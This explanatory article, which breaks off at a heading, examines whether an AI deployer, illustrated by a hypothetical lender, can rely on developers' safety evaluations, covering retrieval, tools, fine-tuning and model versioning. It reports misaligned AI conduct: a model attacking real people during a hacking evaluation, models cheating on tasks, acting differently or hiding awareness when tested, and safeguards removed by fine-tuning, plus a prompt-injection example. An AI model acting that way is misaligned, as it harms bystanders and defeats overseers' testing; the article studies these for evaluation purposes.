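# Whether AI deployers can rely on developers' safety evaluations across jurisdictions

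## What it means to rely on a developer's evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one, for dangerous abilities, harmful outputs or safeguards that fail. A handful of companies train the most capable models and run most of these tests themselves before release. Thousands of banks, hospitals, software firms and public agencies then build on the models under laws that differ from country to country, and most of them see only what the developer chooses to publish about the testing. Whether they can use the published results in place of their own assessment is a question of both measurement and law.

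An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A lender wants an assistant that chats with loan applicants, reads their documents and gives each one a score. It rents a language model from the company that trained it, the upstream developer. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the lender's software sends it text through an API, an interface for programs. The lender's engineers write the instructions, connect the model to the credit files and launch the assistant under the lender's own name. That makes the lender a downstream provider, meaning a firm that builds a system on someone else's model. It also uses the assistant in its own business, so it is the deployer as well; had it bought the assistant from a software house, two firms would hold those roles. The assistant serves applicants in the EU, South Korea, China and the US state of Colorado. (The example assumes a developer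 that sells in all four places, which real ones often do not.)

A deployer relies on a developer's evaluation when it uses that evaluation in place of its own, as evidence or to meet a legal duty. For example, a lender asked how it knows its AI assistant is safe might hand over the developer's test results.

### What developers test, and who could repeat it

Developers publish their results in a system card, a technical report on how they built, tested and released a model. These cards are now long enough that other organizations review them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, examines how far an outsider can verify them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with the same trained weights and different safeguards, is over 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

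Many of those pages concern dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or hack computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming (specialists play the attacker and look for weaknesses) and human uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people at a harmful task. Anthropic had specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. Such a spread is not unusual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the model's tools can all change the outcome.

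Refusal tests are simpler. Anthropic sends the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counts the answers that don't help with the harm. The seven languages include Korean, Mandarin and French but not German or Polish, so the tests cover the lender's customers in Seoul better than those in Warsaw.

The company tested for bias with a standard set of questions called BBQ. One of them describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful; the right answer is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5.1 answered every ambiguous question of this kind correctly, but that result is of very little use to a lender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that read a loan application from a 52-year-old dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wanted $3,064. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English and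 rejected it when it had frequent grammatical errors, although the finances were the same. It gave the credit score as its reason for the rejection. This one pair of answers doesn't show how often such bias occurs, but questions like the BBQ example would not have detected it.

Developers also test how well their models resist attacks such as prompt injection. For example, an applicant might hide a line in an uploaded payslip that tells the assistant to approve the loan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a firm that builds attack tools, using 1,810 curated prompt injection attacks. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the previous model.

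A lender could not redo most of this, because of the cost, the limited access to models and its lack of specialists such as virologists. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and a single pass of one benchmark on a top model can cost $2,829. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely capability testing would cost millions of dollars a year. Access is harder to buy than test runs. Anthropic's biology testers mostly worked with a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual training to refuse, which an ordinary customer cannot rent. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For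 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), even evaluators whom a developer invites in usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests if they get three weeks or less.

But the tests the lender cannot repeat are mostly the ones it least needs to repeat. The test that matters most to the lender is whether the assistant treats similar applicants alike, which the developer has not tested and the lender can. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), two researchers, Vohra and Ravikiran, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a bias that survived statistical correction. They also found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list as strongly as they favoured any demographic group. So a lender can afford to run its own bias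 test, but could easily get it wrong.

### Model and system

Developers mostly test models rather than the systems that deployers run. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each conversation), the data the model can look up, the tools it can use, and the filters on its inputs and outputs.

A model's safety results can vary greatly with how it is deployed. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on its harmful requests in two set-ups. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, with a near-final version of its system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The share of harmful answers was about eleven times lower on claude.ai, although the model weights were the same. Anthropic attributes this to the safety instructions in the system prompt.

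Neither figure is the lender's own, because its prompt deals with income documents and repayment terms. The gap is wider in long conversations. In multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations on the bare API and 94% on claude.ai, though the margins of error are wide (14 and 7 points, respectively). These results matter for a loan assistant because it regularly talks to people who are short of money. Anthropic urges firms that build on the API to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress.

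The same safeguard can have different effects on different models, so a lender cannot add a fixed amount for it to the developer's score. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall.

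*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, calls wrong conclusions that come from treating one part as if it were the whole "abstraction errors". These errors are easy to make when a model has tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models which refuse a harmful request in text will still attempt the forbidden action when they have a tool for it. Testing the finished application as well can still miss problems, because faults can arise between components, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says current evaluations miss these faults.

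### Evidence, legal effect and liability

When the lender hands over the system card, it is answering three questions at once, and they need separate answers.

Whether a developer's evaluation result holds for a deployer's system is a question of evidence that no statute can settle. Borders matter only because languages, applicants and lending practices change with them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that providers supply evidence of what the model can do and where it fails, and that deployers justify why this evidence applies locally and to the decisions they make. *Model Maps* (2026), a framework for tracing which models and datasets a model descends from, likewise says practitioners should justify relying on upstream work for their own use.

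The legal weight of the developer's test may differ in each of the lender's four jurisdictions, even if the assistant is identical in all of them. A regulator may accept the test as fulfilling the lender's duty, accept it as one document among several, or ignore it.

Who pays if it was wrong? That could be the developer, the lender, an insurer, or the rejected applicant, who may never find out.

Suppose one of the four places lets a deployer meet its legal duty to check for bias by holding the developer's bias report. The developer ran BBQ, the model scored very well, and the lender complies by filing the report. But the report is almost worthless as evidence about lending, for the reason the dental hygienist's application illustrates. If the assistant does mark down people who write like foreigners, a court applying ordinary discrimination law may still order the lender to compensate them.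 By contrast, a finding from the dangerous-ability tests that the model gives little help with pathogens very probably holds for a loan assistant too, but a lending regulator has no use for it.

The liability part of that case is plausible. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over several alleged violations, including a failure to test its AI lending models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others. The office also objected to how Earnest had trained the models, so the company had no upstream developer to blame. A lender that rents its model could blame the developer, but that alone would not make the developer pay.

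### What reliance is not

Relying on a developer's evaluation is different from delegating a test. A lender that pays a laboratory to run ten thousand paired applications through its assistant has delegated a test, because the lender chose what to test and the laboratory examined the system in use. A lender that relies on the developer's evaluation is using tests that the developer chose for its own purposes and usually ran before the lender's system existed.

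Relying on a developer's evaluation also differs from trusting its brand, because the deployer is relying on a particular result. On 22 September 2026, for example, nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A clinic that had relied on the original scores now had a reason to reconsider its choice, but one that had picked Astra because OpenAI made it did not.

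A contractual warranty is a promise, usually backed by money, that something is true. It changes who pays for an error but adds no evidence that the claim is true. A developer can warrant a property it never tested, or publish an excellent test while disclaiming every warranty. The warranty also applies only between the parties who signed the contract, which excludes the regulator and the loan applicant.

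### For and against reuse

The case for reusing a developer's evaluation starts with sample size. If a model fails none of *n* independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*.) A lender that runs 300 trials without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, while a developer that runs 300,000 without a failure can rule out rates above about 0.001%. If a thousand lenders each run their own 300 trials, they run as many in total as the developer did, but each can still rule out only rates above 1%. The developer also has better access and specialists, so requiring every deployer to start from scratch seems to put the effort of one strong test into thousands of weaker ones.

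*Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out a method for testing applications, warns that such tests could shift the burden away from the companies that train the models. It presents them as a complement to the developers' own tests.

Even large evaluations can support only limited conclusions, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result can show and checked whether eight evaluation suites were large enough. They were large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. This limit applies to anyone relying on a developer's result, and small private tests can show much less.

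The case against relying on a developer's evaluation is that one error by the developer reaches every deployer. Suppose the developer's tests have a 5% chance of missing some defect, and a typical lender's own test has a 60% chance. Any single lender does far better to rely on the developer. But if every lender does so and the developer misses the defect, they all have it and none of them is looking for it. If ten lenders test independently instead, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one almost certainly finds it and can warn the rest. This argument assumes that lenders test in different ways and tell each other what they find, and both assumptions are doubtful. Lenders that run the same public benchmark will tend to miss the same defects, and firms rarely publicize faults in their own products.

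Errors in a developer's evaluation may not be accidental. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and they note that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication even of the outside assessments they permit. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability: that the testers thought of every route to harm, that failure on the practice task implies failure on the dangerous one, and that the testers got the model to do its best. It argues that if a developer cannot justify these assumptions, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests. A deployer that copies the score into its own file relies on all of these assumptions, usually without having read them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state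 their assumptions and expire automatically when the key ones stop being true.

Both arguments concern properties of the model that are the same for every user, such as its knowledge of pathogens or its general readiness to refuse. The pooling argument does not apply to the loan assistant's own behaviour. No one else is testing how this assistant, with these instructions and credit files, scores an applicant in Korean, so a lender that skips the test is not avoiding duplicate work.

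## When a test result holds for a different system

A score such as "95% harmless" leaves out most of what a lender would need to know before using it. A complete evaluation result specifies the model, its configuration, the inputs, the standard for judging answers, and the failure rate. For example, Anthropic's bare-API figure for Fable 5.1 means that the model, as Anthropic served it at the time and with no system prompt, gave a harmful answer 5.33% of the time on harmful requests in seven languages, judged by Anthropic's own standard of what helps with a harm. The loan assistant has only the model in common with that test, and a court would judge it by discrimination law.

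Even the model may differ from the one tested, because developers can change the model they offer under a product name without notice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced part of a disagreement over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to tests of an earlier version with the same name.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* separates three questions about such a claim. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting where the testers worked, and external validity is whether the conclusion extends to other people, times and workflows. Most problems with relying on a developer's evaluation concern external validity, but problems with the judge concern construct validity, and deployers easily overlook them.

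The judge is usually another AI model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave the same answers from five models to three such judges. On average the three flagged similar shares, with 14% for Meta's LlamaGuard, 17% for Google's ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI. On questions about fraud and scams, however, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks only for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, which mostly leaves out fraud. A lender that read only ShieldGemma's score would conclude that these models almost never help fraudsters. The judges did broadly agree on which conditions made models less safe, so a lender can compare two set-ups scored by the same judge, but not two developers' percentages from different judges.

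### A different mix of users

The simplest change is in who uses the system. Suppose a developer puts its model through 4,000 test conversations, 3,600 in English and 400 in other languages. The model fails 18 of the English ones (0.5%) and 16 of the others (4%), which makes 34 failures in all, or 0.85%. The lender's applicants write in English only 30% of the time. Its expected failure rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by its own mix:

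0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 4% = 2.95%

That is about three and a half times the published figure, for the same model with the same weaknesses.

The lender can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the failure rate for each group. The overall rate would also be 0.85% if the system never failed in English and failed 8.5% of the time in the other languages, and the lender's rate would then be 5.95%. If all the failures were in English, at a rate of 0.94%, the lender's rate would be 0.28%. The same overall rate is therefore consistent with lender rates that differ by a factor of about 20.

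Reweighting also magnifies noise. Sixteen failures in 400 conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 2.4% to 6.4%. This uncertainty matters little to the developer, because these conversations are a tenth of its total, but they are 70% of the lender's. The lender's estimated failure rate of 2.95% could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.6%, even if the English rate is exactly right.

A result with no failures is even weaker evidence. If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the developer's mix of languages. If only 30 of the trials were in other languages, the failure rate in those languages could be as high as 9.5% (the solution of (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05). The lender's overall failure rate could then be 6.7%.

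The calculation assumes that the rate within each group stays the same when the system changes. But "other languages" might mean French and Mandarin in the developer's test and mostly Korean in the lender's business. The topics also differ, and a model that answers safely about weapons in Korean can still answer unsafely about debt. *Measuring What Matters*, from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends test prompts that reflect local language, culture and regulation because English-centred datasets are often inadequate. The lender can make the assumption safer by splitting its users into finer groups, but this leaves fewer tests per group.

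If one group was never tested, a deployer can only calculate a range for the overall rate. Suppose 30% of applicants write in English, 50% in other languages the developer tested, and 20% in Polish, which it did not test. The tested groups contribute 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.15%. The Polish group could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the overall rate lies between 2.15% and 22.15%. Applying the other languages' 4% rate to Polish would be a guess. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that where evidence supports only a range, the institution should ask whether its action is justified throughout that range. Few lenders could justify their action at a rate of 22%.

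A small test would narrow this gap, though. If the lender runs 300 Polish conversations and finds no failures, the top of the range for the Polish failure rate falls to about 2.35%. Another 300 conversations in English would be far less useful. The result wouldn't show that the system is safe in Polish, because a 1% failure rate would still be possible, and with 50,000 Polish conversations a year that would mean 500 failures.

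The lender's own records also leave out some groups. A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to, just as an employer mostly sees the performance of people it hired. It can check its scores against those borrowers repeatedly and still learn very little about the applicants it turned away.

### Changing the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on extra examples, such as the lender's past chats, so that the assistant learns the lender's style. Because this changes the model's weights, a test done before fine-tuning is a test of a different model.

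The best-known experiments in removing models' safeguards are from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. Toh and Jain (2026) collect several of them in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. One team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. Another did similar damage with about a hundred examples. A third removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

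Those teams were trying to break the safeguards, but fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them too, which should worry a lender more. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of a released model does not transfer to models that others derive from it. They see less danger in hosted models, because the provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and cut off access. This gives some protection against attackers, but the provider will see nothing suspicious when a lender tunes a model on polite chats about repayment dates. The experiments used old models, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a current one. A lender that fine-tunes should at least ask whether the provider reran its refusal tests on the tuned version.

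An assistant can also change while its weights stay fixed. Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives, so a test of such an agent goes out of date as the records accumulate. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* examines cases in which a retrieved record turned an agent's response from safe to unsafe. Many of the records were harmless in themselves, but they described what to do without describing when to stop. Instructions for lighting something, for example, are fine in one place and dangerous in another. Similarly, a loan assistant might store a case in which it rightly skipped an income check for an existing customer, then skip the check for a new applicant.

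### Adding documents

Most business assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. This is an obvious way to keep an assistant accurate about loan terms, and one might expect it to make the assistant safer too.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested that expectation in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and had an automated judge label the answers. Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The model was unsafe in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16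 with them.

Dangerous material in Wikipedia explains only a small part of this increase. By the study's count, 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets and 31.5% of the time with the other 5.3%. Weighting the two rates as in the language example gives an overall rate of about 9.2% (0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%). Removing every harmful document would have cut the rate only to 7.9%, about 26 times the rate without retrieval.

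An and colleagues saw models produce harmful answers by twisting innocent documents, for example turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. The models also added dangerous knowledge of their own, even when told to use only the documents. The researchers guess that safety training covers direct questions but not summarising sources.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested what causes the effect, using 346 harmful questions and five fairly small open models. They gave each model the questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

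| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model did worst when a document held the answer. Documents on the same topic mostly left models near or below their starting point, which seems at odds with the 2025 result. The studies used different models and definitions. An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two automated judges flagged it, so some of their "safe" documents may have held part of an answer.

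In both studies, the safest model without documents was usually also the safest with them. The exception in the newer study is Qwen, which the judges rated third safest of the five models without documents but least safe with documents that contained the answer or were on the topic. A lender choosing between Qwen and Gemma on the ordinary safety score would have picked Qwen, the less safe of the two with those documents.

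Neither study closely matches a lender's situation, since both used Wikipedia and English questions, and the newer one left out large commercial models. The four conditions still help in thinking about a particular library. When someone asks the loan assistant about explosives, its product terms and credit files are unrelated documents, and the assistant may well be safer than the bare model. But if the assistant can search the lender's fraud manual, it could retrieve the answer for an applicant who asks which altered payslips get past the checks. The developer's fraud score would then greatly overstate the assistant's safety, and the lender could fix this by removing the manual from the library.

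### Adding tools and chaining components

Agents decide when to search and how to use the results. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with agents built on them that could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% on its own and 68% with Wikipedia. With web search, it refused 55% in one agent framework (the software that runs the agent) and 82% in another. The choice of framework, which a lender's engineers might make in an afternoon, changed the refusal rate by 27 points. GPT-4o-mini, the one commercial model in the study, fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%. Refusal rate is a crude measure, since an agent can answer a delicate question harmlessly, but bias and harmfulness also got worse in the study.

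Yu and colleagues also tried adding safety instructions to the prompt. They conclude that this fails, but their results are mixed. On one bias benchmark, Llama's refusals fell from 80% to 50% with Wikipedia, and the instructions brought them back to 78%. On the harmful requests above, the same instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusals from 85% to 76%. A lender can't count on these instructions to work, but it can test them in its own system.

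*Relevance as a Vulnerability (2026)*, a study of agents that search the web, likewise finds that the harmful content in the answers came from the model rather than the page. It also cites earlier experiments in which safety-trained models complied more readily when they worked through a browser or a series of tools. This fits what *Mind the GAP* found about tools.

Systems with several components raise a further difficulty, since every component can pass its own test without anyone having tested the combination. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the hypothetical example of a company's mental-health chatbot, which could fail without any component malfunctioning. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a rented classifier labels the combined text a crisis. A language model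 then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on an employee who had a bad day.

Engineers sometimes estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the success rates of its components. Three components that each work 99% of the time give 0.99³, or about 97%. This estimate is correct if errors are independent and each component receives the kind of input it was tested on. In the lender's chain, a program that reads documents passes its output to the model that scores applicants. If the program misreads photographed payslips, the model receives garbled incomes, although it was tested on clean ones. The people who photograph their payslips are also unlikely to be a random sample of applicants. Components can reduce the effect of each other's errors too, as when a filter catches a bad answer, so the true figure may be above or below 97%. Finding it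 requires a test of the whole chain, but that test won't show which component caused a failure.

### Findings of danger and findings of safety

These experiments give more reason to doubt a developer's reassuring results than its worrying ones. If a developer reports that its model helped testers write scam emails, the lender should assume that its own assistant could do the same, because one transcript is enough to show that the model can. If the developer reports no such help, the lender learns only that the model didn't help in those attempts. Deployers also tend to add documents, tools, memory and other features that give a model new ways to fail.

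*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in an artificial test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The paper follows up a July 2026 incident in a hacking evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. During the evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they might install. When the researchers reran the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that did not stand up. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

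This asymmetry has counterexamples. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents behaved in safety tests and in real use when they ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, so a customer who applied the test failure rates to its own product would have overestimated its failures. Attacks can also stop working in a new setting. An and colleagues found that prompts that broke through a model's safeguards without retrieval failed when surrounded by retrieved documents. In the table above, unrelated documents cut Ministral's harmful answers from 26.0% to 0.9%.

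The asymmetry still holds in these cases, but more narrowly. A finding of danger carries over only as evidence that the failure is possible, and the failure rate may rise or fall. The weakness remained even when the attack prompts failed, since the researchers recovered part of the effect by tuning the prompts to the documents.

A deployer can sometimes rule out a failure found in the developer's tests. *Measuring What Matters* notes that an application with a poor score may still be fit to launch because, for example, a login requirement can keep most attackers away. A loan scorer with no chat box can't answer questions about pathogens, even if its underlying model could. So a finding of danger should stand until the deployer can point to the feature of its system that removes the danger. A finding of safety should carry over only if the deployer has a positive reason to think it applies.

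If a test shows that a model can't give dangerous help, the result also holds for less dangerous configurations of that model, provided that the testers tried hard enough and nobody later adds a tool that supplies the missing skill. Barnett and Thiergart say that to test for misuse, evaluators may need models without safety training and the ability to fine-tune them, while the public gets only monitored access through an API. If specialists with all those advantages can't get useful help with a pathogen, a loan applicant using a lender's weaker version of the same model almost certainly can't either.

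Hacking tests work the same way. Anthropic describes it as standard to run them without the cyber safeguards in its released models. Such a test overstates the released product's failure rate, so a clean result would be reassuring. Refusal scores have no such margin, because they measure what a model declines to do in one set-up, and the retrieval experiments show that this may be a poor guide to what it declines in another.

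### Models that suspect a test

A model may also be able to recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave differently in real use. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch this, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

In some experiments, models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo (2026)* had models control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The effect on outcomes was not systematic, though. In one episode, a model noted that the scene was a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the dangerous pour. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step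 Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark. With it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose, or a false one, shifted its score substantially in opposite directions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with published weights and found that 24 could detect tests better than chance. How well a model detected tests did not predict how much its behaviour shifted, so a single awareness score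 can't be used to correct test results.

A lender also can't work out the correction from a system card. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card doesn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

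The most promising remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment (2026)* tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model showed signs of knowing it was being tested far more often in conventional evaluations than in real traffic, while the rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes a similar check, in which the developer compares how often the model mentions being in a test during evaluations and during real use.

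### Tests that only the developer can run

Both checks need real traffic from many customers, which the developer or the host has and a lender doesn't. Developers can fairly say that some tests will always be theirs to run. The clearest cases are the dangerous-ability tests, which need a model without its usual refusals, and the hacking tests without safeguards. Checking whether a model recognizes a test without saying so is another, since Anthropic's reviewers use interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity and an API customer sees only text.

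Contracts can prevent deployers from running further tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their experiment because asking the harmful questions would have violated the terms of service. They encourage researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. A lender that wanted to produce the table above for its own rented model would face the same obstacle. The developer could easily produce it, and the column for documents that contain the answer would interest customers who use retrieval.

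The reply doesn't apply to tests of the finished assistant, which ordinary organisations already run. *Measuring What Matters* describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. Its staff wrote 1,600 basic prompts suited to public services, made 33,600 harder ones by wrapping them in known attack templates, and sent them to each chatbot through a single interface, as a user would. The chatbots responded quite differently because they were set up differently. The tests also revealed problems early enough for the teams to fix them.

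Only the developer can supply the failure counts by language and risk category, and publishing them would take almost no extra work because they already exist behind the headline score. If the developer published them along with the configuration, the judge and the conditions under which it expects the result to hold, the lender could calculate its own 2.95% figure and immediately see that nobody had tested Polish.

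## Whether the model served is the model that was tested

Failure counts by language help a lender only if they come from the model it rents, and it has no direct way to check this, because it sees only a model name and the answers that come back. The snapshot that the developer tested, the name that the lender's software sends and the service that a host delivers under that name can be three different things. (A host is a company that runs models for customers. It may be the developer itself or a cloud firm such as Amazon.)

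*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosted models, splits a host's claim about what it serves into five parts: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the text-generation settings, and the interface's behaviour, such as how it formats tool calls. A product name like "GPT-5" identifies only the model family.

### Names that move

Some model names are aliases that the developer can redirect to a newer snapshot. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat. A lender that tested its assistant on the first release and never changed its own code would have been running the tenth by the end of that period.

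DeepSeek's *Change Log* records each of these upgrades, so customers who read it knew about them. The upgrades continued in July 2026, when DeepSeek updated the model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash. It kept the architecture and size and repeated only the post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model what to refuse, among other things. The log entry for this update lists nine benchmark scores, all for ability. In September, DeepSeek retired that model and pointed the name to a successor with a new architecture.

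Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic said in 2025 that it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and it advised customers to use dated names in production.

### What developers publish

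*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures how well an outsider can connect a developer's published tests to the model it serves. It scores nine developers with a public API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). The scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and the link between evaluations and served models, with four more for hosts.

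One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so a second rater might have changed some of the counts by one or two. The zeros are more reliable, because a single counterexample would have disproved them and the rater searched for one each time.

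| What an outsider can find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to pin one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the tested snapshot | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 is typical. It gives results by category for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them.

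Anthropic is the one developer that names its tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some of the scores for dangerous abilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. A maximum is still useful to a lender. Suppose three snapshots score 20%, 35% and 30% on a hacking test and the developer reports 35%. If the released model is one of the three, its own score can't be higher than that, so a low maximum is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. But the maximum doesn't estimate how the released model behaves, so it isn't comparable with another developer's single-snapshot score.

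Abraham and Bucknall don't conclude that developers test carelessly, and they note that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Six of the nine developers document substantial re-evaluation at major releases.

### What a host can change

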